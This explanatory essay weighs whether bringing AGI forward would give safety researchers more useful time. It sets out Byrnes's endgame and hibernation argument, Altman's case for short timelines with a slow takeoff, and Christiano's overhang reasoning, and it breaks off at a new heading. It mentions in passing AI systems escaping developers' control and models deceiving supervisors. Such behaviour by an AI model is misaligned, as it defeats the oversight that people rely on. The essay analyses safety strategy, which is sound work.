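# Whether bringing forward the arrival of AGI to give safety researchers more time is a sound strategy

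## What it would mean to bring AGI forward for the sake of safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual work, from writing software and running experiments to planning a business. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Many people inside and outside those companies expect AGI to do enormous good but also fear that it could go badly wrong. If a system as capable as its developers had goals they did not intend, they might permanently lose control of it. AI safety research, which aims to prevent this, includes training systems to have the goals their developers want (alignment), looking inside them to see how they reach their answers (interpretability), and testing them for dangerous behaviour.

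Most people who worry about AGI want more time before it arrives, but a minority has argued that it should arrive sooner. They think the most useful safety research requires studying AGI, or something close to it, and that an earlier arrival would give researchers more time to do so. Critics think this is a simple mistake about dates. Some versions of the argument are more careful, however, and the head of OpenAI has held one of them.

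### The interval, the endgame and deployment

The term "endgame" comes from *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety. It means the last stretch before people work with AGI algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control and cause a catastrophe, and may include some time after that point. "Endgame safety" is the safety work that people could not do, or did not do, earlier. Byrnes gives the example of checking each line of an AGI's source code for what would happen if it had a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit, and writing tests to catch the failure. Nobody can do this until the code exists. Byrnes acknowledges that there is no sharp line between endgame work and other safety work.

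The interval is the time between now and the start of the endgame. Safety researchers also work during the interval, using the theories and weaker systems available to them. In deployment, which follows the endgame, AGI is used in the world at large.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a similar timeline. It defines the launch date as T = T_agi + T_pause, where T_agi is the time from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy and T_pause is any further delay that people choose before deploying it. Bostrom's dividing line is a little later than Byrnes's, and his endgame covers the last part of T_agi and all of T_pause. He concedes that there may be a long run of partial deployments rather than a single launch, but he keeps the single date because it makes the structure of the choice easier to see.

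Suppose the endgame would begin in six years and last for two if nobody interfered, but somebody brings its start forward by three years.

| | Interval | Endgame | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 6 years | 2 years | year 8 |
| Earlier start, endgame unchanged | 3 years | 2 years | year 5 |
| Earlier start, longer endgame | 3 years | 4 years | year 7 |

If the endgame stays the same length, researchers get the same two years with near-AGI systems and lose three years of earlier work, which illustrates Byrnes's objection. If the endgame grows to four years, they lose three years of the interval and gain two years of endgame. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more they can learn in a year with near-AGI systems than in a year without them. Acceleration always shortens the interval, but people disagree about whether it lengthens the endgame, and by how much.

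Takeoff is the rise from the first AGI-like systems to far more capable ones. A slow takeoff lasts for years, so people can study each generation of systems and correct its faults before the next one arrives. A fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or less. A slow takeoff tends to lengthen the endgame, the time people have to work on these systems, but people's decisions also affect its length. A deliberate pause could lengthen the endgame whatever the pace of the technology, and a race between developers could shorten it.

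Overhang is unused room for progress. If computer chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful for ten years while nobody knows how to build AGI, data centres will already have the hardware to run it in vast numbers when somebody finds the method, and capability will jump. If somebody found the method ten years earlier, developers would have to wait for the chips, and capability would rise more gradually. Chips are the usual example, but ideas can also accumulate. Bostrom describes a pause on AI development during which work on hardware and algorithms continues. When the pause ends, developers can use the advances in both at once.

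### How people speed AGI up

The most direct way to bring AGI forward is to train larger models. A company that spends more on chips, data centres and training runs will sooner reach whatever capabilities scale can deliver. Researchers can also publish ideas that make AI more capable, so that every other developer can use them. And companies can release products that bring in money. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed investors and rivals that there was a market, and much of the money that followed went into the next models.

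Even sharing an idea in conversation could bring AGI forward. Byrnes says other safety researchers sometimes ask him how he thinks people will eventually build AGI. He declines to answer because his opinions are useless if they are wrong and might speed up the arrival of AGI if they are right. When they object that the answer would help with good safety research, Byrnes doesn't dispute it. He replies that somebody will publish the missing idea sooner or later, and that there is plenty of other safety work to do until then.

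Developers in these cases can bring AGI forward without wanting it sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes acceleration as a side effect of a strategy meant to reduce risk. His company tries to set an example of careful development that others will copy, and the example is more influential if Anthropic leads the field, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By 2026 developers also have a way to influence AGI's timing that hardly existed three years earlier. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the main reason progress has sped up since the summer. A laboratory that decides how freely a new model may help build the next one is therefore also partly deciding when AGI arrives.

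It is uncertain how far any one person or company can move that date. Bostrom thinks T_agi is hard to shift by much because technical difficulty and competitive investment largely fix it, while company leaders or governments may have more choice over T_pause. Shortening the interval is easier than lengthening it, because a single laboratory can shorten it slightly on its own, but to lengthen it, the laboratory usually needs its rivals to hold back as well.

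"Sooner" here means sooner than AGI would otherwise arrive. Someone can oppose a pause without favouring acceleration. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to less scrupulous countries, or governments might pass rules that add paperwork without addressing the real dangers. These are good reasons to distrust a badly designed pause, but they don't settle whether anyone should make AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

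### Three aims that people confuse

People want AGI sooner for different reasons, and the same act, such as a larger training run, can serve all of them.

Some people want AGI sooner for its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and in his September essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. To someone who reasons this way, delay means more deaths, even if it has no effect on safety.

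Others want their own side to build AGI first. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that when several heads of AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, influential technology figures, including the former Trump official David Sacks, answered that slowing down would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Amodei, who wants to slow down, agrees that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In a race, the date AGI arrives matters only through its effect on who builds it first. A country can stay ahead without bringing AGI forward by holding its rival back, for example with controls on chip exports. The race does affect safety in one way, because a developer with a long lead (the time by which it is ahead of the next developer) can use some of that time for caution.

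This section is about the remaining aim, which is to bring AGI forward so that safety research goes better. Unlike the others, this aim depends on an earlier start making the endgame longer or the research in it more productive. If it did neither, someone who wants cures would still want AGI sooner, as would someone who expects a rival to win otherwise, but someone concerned only with safety research would no longer have a reason to hurry.

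In practice, few people hold just one of these views, and a company that profits from speed has an obvious interest in finding the safety argument convincing. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The benefits of AGI also matter. If each year of delay means many deaths that AGI could have prevented, a person might reasonably accept an earlier date at some loss to safety, depending on how large that loss is.

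### The main participants

Byrnes opposes acceleration because he thinks an earlier endgame only makes endgame research happen sooner and loses the work that would otherwise have come first. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that many at his company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow, partly because an early start would leave less overhang.

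Paul Christiano, who helped develop the now standard technique of training language models on human feedback, has argued that slowing progress early can lead to faster and more abrupt change later. In 2023, AI strategy researchers Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz examined Altman's claim and asked whether short timelines and a slow takeoff really go together.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He finds that, under many assumptions, they do best if developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

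### Where matters stand in December 2026

Leading researchers now speak of AGI as a few years away. Google DeepMind described it as close in September, when it launched an institute to study what follows AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In October Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chair, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for recognising one (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*). He had called AGI within five years very likely in April and spoken of three to five years in June, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*).

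Hassabis has a stake in the technology, but the recent record gives little reason to think that people in his position merely exaggerate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. A forecast two or three years ahead could miss by more than that.

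Some of the same leaders want to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed him within the day. On 30 November he repeated the call in more detail, while still rejecting a pause. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own statement that day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* commits to "continue building smarter AI" but also proposes limiting how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, although in October he had told the *Journal* that bad regulation was worse than none. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", rules that favour large companies because start-ups cannot afford to comply. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen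 (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

In 2023, Byrnes allowed that the endgame might already have begun, but he did not believe it had. If Hassabis is right, at most two or three years remain before the endgame, and perhaps none. A developer who speeds up now could therefore shorten that interval only a little, and might mostly shorten the endgame instead.

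## The argument that an earlier endgame moves safety work without adding any

Byrnes argues in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that the importance of endgame safety is no reason to want to start it as soon as possible. He agrees that the work is important and unavoidable, because people will learn some things about AGI only while they are building it, and he doubts that anyone denies this. But he asks, "What's the rush?", since the endgame will come sooner or later and researchers can do endgame safety then.

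### Researchers in hibernation

Byrnes compares bringing the endgame forward by N years to having every alignment and strategy researcher hibernate for N years and then go back to work. Nobody would recommend that, because researchers who stayed awake could do whatever work was possible in those years and afterwards still do everything the hibernators did.

The shift argument is that bringing the endgame forward moves the safety work done during it to an earlier date without adding any. Suppose the endgame is ten years away and will last two. If nobody interferes, researchers get ten years of ordinary work and then two years with near-AGI systems. If developers bring the endgame forward by five years, researchers get five years of ordinary work and still only two with near-AGI systems. The result would be the same if the endgame began on its original date but researchers slept for five of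 the years before it. In both cases they lose five years of work and gain nothing.

Let w be the safety progress that researchers make in a year of the interval, and e the progress they make in a year of the endgame. They make 10w + 2e in total without acceleration, and 5w + 2e with it. Acceleration therefore reduces the total by 5w, however large e is, because both plans include the same two years with near-AGI systems. This is awkward for accelerationists, who usually start from the claim that e is very large.

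Byrnes calls hibernation "strictly worse" than working through, meaning that it is worse in one way and better in none.

### What has to be true for the loss to be strict

Hibernation and acceleration leave researchers with the same amount of work, but they differ in what happens to everyone else. While the researchers hibernate, the rest of the world carries on for five years. Factories make more chips, companies enter the field, governments change, and people fall ill and die. If developers bring AGI forward, those five years do not pass before the endgame. Acceleration is therefore strictly worse only if none of this matters and if the lost work had some value. Byrnes does not list his premises, but he needs four:

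1. The endgame is equally long whenever it begins.
2. Safety work in the interval is worth something.
3. The same people and the same developers are there at the end.
4. Waiting costs nothing in itself.

Every case for acceleration has to deny at least one of these.

Kaj Sotala (2022), a former AI strategy researcher, denied in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* that the endgame is equally long whenever it begins. He thought that work on AI capabilities would probably go more slowly now than later, when people would have more computing power and a better understanding of the brain. If people put it off, progress might come in a sudden spurt and leave no time to turn the new knowledge into safer systems. He gave the example of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that was studying language models in the hope that the lessons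 would carry over to more powerful AI. Redwood could not have begun before deep learning produced such models, and it would have had less time if deep learning had arrived later and developed faster.

Someone who replied to Sotala compared two hypothetical plans. In one, researchers have ten years but see the kind of system that will become AGI only in the last two. In the other, they have six years and see it throughout. If the years in which they can see it count as endgame, the longer plan yields 8w + 2e and the shorter one 6e, so the shorter plan is better whenever e is more than twice w. The value of an endgame year now affects which plan is better because the two plans no longer contain the same number of them. However, the example favors acceleration by assuming that the endgame starts eight years earlier while AGI arrives only four years earlier, so half of the advance becomes extra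 endgame.

Sotala also came close to saying that work done in the interval is worthless, at least in his former field. He had studied how quickly an AI might become superintelligent and how that might lead to disaster, but he kept thinking that a whole paper might be meaningless if a single assumption about the nature of AGI turned out to be false. He eventually moved on to other work. Byrnes replies to this kind of pessimism by linking to work already under way, including seven projects of his own, a list of 200 projects in interpretability, and research on getting a model to report what it knows. A commenter on his essay granted that alignment researchers would at some point have stopped making progress if machine learning had frozen at its 2007 level for fifty years, but thought that the field in 2023 was very far from that point.

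Even if Sotala's pessimism were right about all current safety research, it would not be a reason to hurry. If w is zero, a two-year endgame yields a total of 2e whether it comes after ten years or five. Someone who believes that current safety research is worthless would therefore expect an earlier endgame to lose no useful safety work, but would need some other reason to want one.

Researchers will need time even if they hand most of their work to AIs. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, makes this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He expects automated alignment research to help a great deal, because human researchers are too scarce and slow, but how much the AIs achieve will still depend on how long they have. His point applies to every stage of AI development, though he thinks a wiser civilisation would hold back most as it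 approached transformatively powerful systems. On this view, a year of the interval could be worth much less than a year of the endgame, but the shift argument only requires it to be worth something.

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay questioned whether the leading developers would still be the same when the endgame began. Suppose it begins when AI systems can do half of the research that people did in 2022. At the start of 2023, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had the most powerful models, and Anthropic focused on safety. If the endgame had begun then, about a third of automated research might have gone into safety. But after two more years, two other large companies and three start-ups might have caught up, none of them much interested in safety, and the share would have fallen to about an eighth.

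The commenter acknowledged that this argument depends on three assumptions. AI systems short of AGI must be able to do useful alignment research, they must be safe enough to be trusted with it, and people who care about safety must have some way to bring the endgame forward. A further difficulty is that the amount of safety research is the same whether one company in three does it or one in eight. The larger group does more capability research, which would do harm by shortening the endgame. The example also has the newcomers arriving on the same date whatever the leaders do, but a leap that started the endgame early could attract money and rivals, as ChatGPT's release did.

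Safety researchers may also be better prepared if the endgame comes later. One reply to Sotala pointed out that efforts to recruit and train them were only just starting. Organisers needed time to improve their programmes, and students needed time to complete them and then build careers. If that is right, acceleration loses the work that would have been done in the interval and also leaves fewer trained researchers for the endgame.

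Few people would accept that waiting costs nothing, but its costs do not make the loss of safety work any smaller.

### Asking for capability ideas now

Few safety researchers decide when a company trains its next model, but many discuss with each other how AGI might work. Byrnes applies the shift argument on a small scale when he refuses to tell colleagues how he expects people to build AGI. He thinks a colleague who wants his opinions for safety work is trying to do endgame safety now, and should instead wait for someone to publish the answer or plan for each possible answer.

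A commenter called Lone Pine replied that the secrecy is itself the problem, because engineers cannot solve a problem they are not allowed to discuss freely. Lone Pine argued that by the endgame everyone will know the dangerous secrets, or it will be too late to keep them, so researchers will be able to work without censorship. Lone Pine thought this was why some of them wanted to reach that point.

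In his answer, Byrnes imagined that he had Secret Knowledge X, a key ingredient of AGI, which would enable someone else to work out Alignment Idea Y. He would still rather that person wait until somebody else published X. Suppose this will happen in three years, and that AGI will follow five years later because developers lacked only X. If Byrnes publishes X today, work on Y starts three years sooner, but AGI also arrives three years sooner. Researchers still have five years to work on Y, but they lose three years of other safety work.

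This depends on X being the bottleneck for developers. If they also lack several other ideas that will take eight years to find whatever Byrnes does, he can publish X now and give his colleague three more years to work on Y without changing when AGI arrives. So his answer is strong for ideas whose absence is delaying AGI, but weak for ideas that would help safety researchers a lot and developers only a little. It may be hard to know in advance which kind an idea is, and Byrnes has some reason to stay silent when he is unsure, because he cannot take back what he has said.

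Byrnes could also privately tell one trusted colleague, who would then start on Y while developers still lacked X. He mentions this option in a footnote but sets it aside because he may not know the colleague well or the colleague may intend to publish, and because keeping secrets can be "a giant awful mess" that he does not want to impose on anyone. These practical objections would matter less between people who work closely together.

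Byrnes also considered a case in which DeepMind discovers X and hides it from competitors, so nobody ever publishes it. Someone on DeepMind's safety team can then work out Y. Since the other companies lack X, DeepMind can also go more slowly and spend more time on endgame safety. That would be good for the world, though it would not help a researcher outside DeepMind who had asked the question.

Lone Pine is right that secrecy makes a year of the interval less productive, perhaps much less for people who study the design of AGI itself. But the interval still has value, because plenty of safety work on existing models needs no secrets. And once researchers in the endgame can talk freely about how to build AGI, everyone who wants to build it will benefit too.

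### Whether anyone holds the view that Byrnes attacks

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, downvoted the essay because he thought Byrnes had misrepresented his opponents. Shah did not know of anyone who seriously believed that the endgame should come sooner merely so that people could get to work on it, and he would have bet that such people were rare. He predicted that the essay would mainly make readers who already agreed with Byrnes more confident, because they would think the other side stupid. Byrnes had linked to Sotala's post as an example of the view. But Sotala's argument is clearly different from sending researchers to sleep, because his opening paragraphs said that early capability research would give people a longer period for effective safety work.

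Byrnes maintained that some people did hold the crude view. He offered Lone Pine's comment as a probable example and admitted he was having trouble finding others. He also added a warning to the essay that a bad argument for a conclusion does not rule out good ones, and now described Sotala's post as only close to the view he was attacking. He moved a discussion of the better argument from a footnote into the main text and expanded it. He said he regretted being snarkier than usual, and Shah withdrew his vote.

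On this evidence, Shah was right that the crude view is rare. Even Lone Pine wanted the endgame because it would end secrecy, not just out of eagerness to begin. But people can rely on a bad argument without stating it. Byrnes thought Sotala's reasoning sometimes slipped into this one, and Shah conceded that was plausible. An accelerationist who describes how much researchers will learn from near-AGI systems may seem to have argued for building them sooner, but researchers would learn the same things if the systems came later.

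Byrnes had been more careful the year before, when he first made the hibernation comparison in a comment on Sotala's post. He wrote that the comparison holds if more capability research now does not make the development of AGI more gradual. If it does, he thought there was "at least a chance" that such research does more good than harm. He called this the real crux for him.

### The three-step version

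The edited essay sets out the better argument in three steps:

- (A) Endgame safety is the main thing that people should be thinking about.
- (B) Endgame safety is likelier to succeed if it happens sooner.
- (C) Therefore people should make the endgame happen as soon as possible.

Byrnes calls this the "more sensible cousin" of the crude argument and gives Sotala and Shah as examples of people who make it, but he still strongly disagrees with it.

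The crude argument lacked step B. The main reason Byrnes has encountered for believing it is that an earlier start leaves less idle computing power to absorb, so takeoff is slower and researchers are less short of time. Suppose the endgame begins N years sooner and lasts x years longer, and that a year before the endgame is worth w to researchers and a year during it is worth e. They lose Nw and gain xe. If they lose five years before the endgame, and a year during it is worth ten times as much, they break even with six extra months of endgame. If it is worth only twice as much, they need two and a half extra years. Step A therefore matters a great deal once step B is true, but if x is zero, researchers gain nothing however large e is. C follows only if step B is still true after counting the preparation that researchers lose.

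Byrnes objects mainly to A, because he expects researchers in the endgame to be desperately short of time and thinks hiring more of them would not make up for it. He also calls B fragile, because believing it requires guessing which bottlenecks developers and safety researchers will hit, and in what order. Sotala worried that if people delayed capability research, a better understanding of the brain would make it go too fast when it resumed. Byrnes replied that a better understanding of the brain might equally be what starts the endgame, in which case Sotala ought to want more of that understanding now. He also believed there was already more than enough computing power for AGI once somebody knew how to build it.

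In the neuroscience example, the same advance can easily count for or against acceleration. If it comes before the other missing pieces, it goes unused at first and makes later progress more sudden, but if it comes last, it determines when AGI arrives. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of B, but it does not show that B is false. Assuming that the endgame will be equally long whenever it begins is also a guess about bottlenecks.

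The two guesses carry different risks, however. Bringing the endgame forward by five years certainly loses five years of earlier work, but it lengthens the endgame only if the guess about bottlenecks is right. In his comment on Sotala's post, Byrnes added that the most valuable early work may be finding out which kinds of AGI people should try to build. Researchers have to finish that work before developers build the wrong kind, so a longer endgame might come too late to help.

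## The argument that an earlier start makes the endgame longer

Byrnes's comparison with hibernation fails if an earlier endgame is also a longer one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay he wrote for OpenAI in February 2023, Sam Altman argued that it would be. The timeline, meaning the time left until AGI, might be short or long, and takeoff might be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

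| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Little preparation, long endgame | Little preparation, short endgame |
| AGI late | Much preparation, long endgame | Much preparation, short endgame |

Altman expected an early AGI to bring a slow takeoff because developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of an overhang in computing power. A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe and to adapt to it.

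How much overhang a delay in AGI creates depends on the reason for the delay. If AGI is hard to build and developers spend ten years training ever larger models in search of it, they will use new chips as they arrive and leave few of them idle. If developers instead stop looking for ten years, they will have a decade of better chips available when they resume. Altman's reason applies to this second kind of delay. An early AGI could also come with a large overhang if somebody found the missing idea while companies could still afford to spend ten times as much on computing.

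Altman proposed starting early and slowing down later. He wrote in his essay that the final stages would probably go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

One commenter on the essay suspected that Altman had found a justification for something he wanted to do anyway, and thought that ChatGPT had made rivals race harder. But the commenter did not think the idea was crazy, having come across the point about coordination a few years earlier from someone who was not running a giant AI company.

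### The argument in four steps

Altman stated the argument in one sentence. Later in 2023, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz spelled out the rest in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, but they wanted to write a version that Altman would recognise as his own view. Neither was fully convinced, but they found the argument stronger than they had expected.

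The argument begins with the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. Altman usually said only "slow", but Hadshar and Lintz add "continuous", meaning that capabilities rise without sudden jumps. A takeoff can be fast and still be continuous. Continuity matters because developers may rely on each generation of models to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. That could work even if the generations followed each other quickly, as long as each was only a little more capable than the last. After a large jump, the older model might be no help, and existing safety measures and laws might be inadequate for the new one.

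A disadvantage of a slow takeoff is that more companies have time to catch up and powerful models spread more widely. Hadshar and Lintz think short timelines partly make up for this. If AGI comes soon, today's leading Western companies will probably still be ahead, and they may coordinate with each other better than whoever would replace them.

The second step is that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Hadshar and Lintz concede that if takeoff would be equally slow either way, it would be safer for AGI to come late, because people would have just as long an endgame and more time before it. In the table, the bottom left box is therefore better than the top left one. They recommend the top left only because they doubt that people can reach the bottom left by waiting.

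This concession brings them much closer to Byrnes. They accept that the interval is worth having, but would give it up for a longer endgame. It also means that a way to delay AGI without speeding up takeoff would be better than their plan. A reader of their post suggested slowing chip-making. It depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so a few of the companies or governments involved could slow it down for everybody. If chips and AI research slowed together, less unused computing power would build up.

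Hadshar and Lintz give several reasons for thinking that developers could coordinate more easily in 2023 than later. Only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most acknowledged that AI was dangerous. Training a leading model took so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. Over time, stronger commercial incentives, lower entry costs and employees leaving to found rivals could all increase the number of companies. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that a longer wait gives Chinese companies more chance to overtake Western ones and gives China time to make advanced chips at home.

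Hadshar and Lintz's other reason is overhang, which they think was plausibly low in 2023 compared with later years. A breakthrough in chip technology or a surge in funding could suddenly increase the supply of computing power available for training. A ban on large training runs would add to the overhang directly. They admit in footnotes that both reasons could fail. Future companies might be more cautious than today's if people come to understand the risks much better, and a more intense race might use up the spare computing power as fast as it appears.

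Third, they argue that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems. Governments tend to regulate in response to things that have happened, so the time between the appearance of powerful systems and AGI is the most useful to them. Ordinary people can also learn to use AI and to defend themselves against its harmful effects. The argument needs this claim because an earlier start leaves less time overall, and the gain from a slower takeoff might otherwise be smaller than that loss.

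Hadshar and Lintz conclude that a leading company might be right to use up all the available overhang, even though this brings AGI closer, so that later progress is more gradual. They also conclude that it might be right to release a powerful model instead of holding it back. If it held the model back, another company would probably release something similar before long, and the public would meet the new capabilities in a larger jump. Both conclusions suit a company that wants to train and sell large models, so it is useful to have the reasoning from two outsiders who were unsure of it.

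The last step in the argument is that people could get through a short timeline and a slow takeoff safely. Even if this is the safest of the four paths, it might still be very dangerous. Hadshar and Lintz say they understand this step least well, because it depends on how hard alignment is and neither of them is a technical expert. In the hopeful story, safety tests reveal a dangerous capability, and the leading companies agree to slow down before anyone releases a truly dangerous system. Meanwhile, AI assistants too weak to be dangerous help researchers align slightly stronger assistants, which then help align stronger ones. This is easier if alignment research is much easier to check than to produce. One reader doubted that people could keep checking it once the systems were smarter than they were.

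### Progress that people put off

Paul Christiano reached a similar view while defending his own research. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. Critics said this had made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang of its own, because people would have kept underestimating what language models could do, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out.

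Christiano thinks the same about spending. If people hold back the growth of training runs now, companies will start from a smaller budget and can increase it faster later. He would much rather the first systems able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company may manage to increase its spending on a run tenfold in a year from $1 billion, but it will struggle to do so from $10 billion.

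This view rests on Christiano's belief that the great majority of effective safety work will come when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. Researchers can then study the faults they worry about, such as deceiving supervisors, in systems that show them. Christiano concluded only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. His argument makes safety research with a useful commercial by-product look much less harmful, but a company needs a stronger argument to justify speeding up on purpose. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI only a few days closer.

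Sotala made a similar argument in 2022, since he also thought that work on capabilities would go faster if people left it until later. As an example of what researchers can learn from more capable systems, he cited InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that produced confident nonsense when people asked it about something it had no information about. This gave researchers a concrete case of something like deception to study, and it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to help, because customers want answers they can trust.

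A commenter on Sotala's post objected that most capability research teaches people little about how AI works. An engineer who tries a new engine and finds that it runs surprisingly well has learned almost nothing about why, and has to fill it with thermometers and pressure gauges to find out. The reply was that nobody can put gauges in an engine that doesn't exist yet. Both points are reasonable, and together they show that a longer endgame is valuable only to the extent that researchers use it to study how AI systems work.

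### How much longer the endgame has to be

Christiano also quantified the trade-off in a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture argued that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad if AGI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. It allowed that circumstances might require acceleration, but wanted far better evidence than people usually offer. Christiano replied that slowing progress had a hidden downside, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later.

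This is the same trade as in the three-step argument that Byrnes discusses, and it is easier to follow in ordinary years. If acceleration makes the endgame start a years sooner and last d years longer, and a year of the endgame is worth k ordinary years to safety, the net gain is

kd − a

so acceleration helps only if kd is greater than a. The same condition can be written as d/a > 1/k. The left side is the share of the lost time that people get back during the endgame.

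| | Years lost before the endgame (a) | Years added to the endgame (d) | Value of an endgame year (k) | Net gain in ordinary years | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift argument | 1 | 0 | any | −1 | −1 year |
| Christiano's example | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 years |
| More valuable endgame | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | +4 | −0.5 years |
| More valuable endgame, little time regained | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | −0.5 | −0.95 years |

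The first row is Byrnes's shift argument, in which the endgame does not grow.

In Christiano's example, AI looks a year more advanced than it otherwise would, but the end of the process comes only half a year sooner, because progress also depends on companies raising their spending, on better chips, on people training to work in the field and on others building products. Impressive models encourage all of this, but it still takes time. People therefore lose a year now and get back half a year later, so they break even if later years are twice as valuable.

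A reader of Hadshar and Lintz reached the same exchange rate by considering a pause. Suppose better algorithms and better chips contribute equally to progress. If research on algorithms stops for six months while chips keep improving, half of the usual progress builds up as overhang, which developers can use when they resume. The pause gives people six more months now but takes away three later, so it is worthwhile only if later months are worth less than twice as much as present ones.

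If k is ten, the same half-year is worth five ordinary years, and acceleration produces a net gain of four. It would break even if it made the endgame only five weeks longer. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, although he expected the average difference to be smaller. Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz also suggested a factor of ten, because alignment research had seemed stuck before GPT-3.5 and some of its early assumptions had turned out to be wrong.

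Values of k this high make a very strong argument for acceleration only if d is well above zero, and it is not obvious that d is above zero at all. Conjecture had drawn progress as an exponential curve and argued that a small early push would bring catastrophe much closer. But somebody pointed out in the discussion that if a push moves an exponential curve forward by a year, every later milestone arrives exactly one year sooner. That makes the push less alarming than Conjecture thought, but the endgame then starts and ends a year sooner, so d is zero. The endgame gets longer only if progress slows down after the push, because developers have used up the easy ideas or have to wait for something they cannot hurry.

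The slowdown also has to come at the right time. If developers use up the easy ideas this year and progress is slower next year, long before the endgame, then the endgame starts at about the date it would have anyway and lasts just as long, so using the ideas early does very little harm but brings no benefit.

Another participant in that discussion imagined an ideal case in which AGI is known to be ten years away and pressing a button makes five years of capability research happen at once. All such research then stops for five years before continuing exactly as it would have. Safety researchers get five extra years with much better models, and AGI still arrives in ten years. In that case, nearly everyone who cares about safety should press the button. In real life, nothing enforces the five-year pause. Investors see the better models and put in more money, and developers learn from using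 them.

Some people effectively assume the waiting period by treating the end date of takeoff as fixed. A commenter discussing *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* agreed that, if that date could not move, a later start would mean a faster takeoff. But the date can move, and anything that speeds up AI in general, such as Altman's plan to have more AI chips made, may move it. His plan would do little to slow the last stretch of progress if the extra chips were ready in time for it.

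### Work that needs calendar time

Acceleration can increase the amount of safety work done before AGI while reducing the time available for it. In the example with k at ten, researchers gain the equivalent of four ordinary years of work, but AGI still arrives half a year earlier. In general, the total time before AGI falls by a − d.

Suppose the interval would last six years and the endgame two. Acceleration shortens the interval by two years and lengthens the endgame by one, leaving four years followed by three. If an endgame year is worth ten ordinary ones, the total rises from 26 to 34. But the whole period shrinks from eight years to seven. A research programme that takes eight years because each step depends on the result of the one before would finish in time without acceleration but not with it, even if more people were hired.

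For this kind of work, a year has the same value whenever it comes, so k is one and acceleration is a net loss whenever d is smaller than a. Byrnes includes conceptual research, persuading people of unfamiliar ideas and building complicated safety tools in this category. No single value of k therefore fits all safety research. It can be ten for testing models and one for developing the theory needed to choose the tests, and without that theory, the value for testing may be much less than ten.

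Overhang on its own is unlikely to make d larger than a. At best, an early push uses up progress that would have come later, so the end arrives on its original date and people regain all the time they lost. The end will come later than it otherwise would only if somebody decides to slow down. This makes coordination more important to Altman's argument than his brief mention of it suggests. If an early start made it easier for companies to agree on a long pause near the end, even the slow kinds of research could benefit.

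Hadshar and Lintz illustrated their post with a graph in which capabilities reached the same level at the same time whether takeoff was slow or fast. One reader thought this made a slow takeoff look better than it is, because developers in a slow takeoff use tools such as GPT-4 to help them do AI research. If nobody released such tools until somebody could build superintelligence, the reader argued, people would have more time overall. But the reader added that people who reached dangerous capabilities that way would know less when they got there, because some of what they learn from improving AI also helps to make it safe.

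### The turning point at GPT-3

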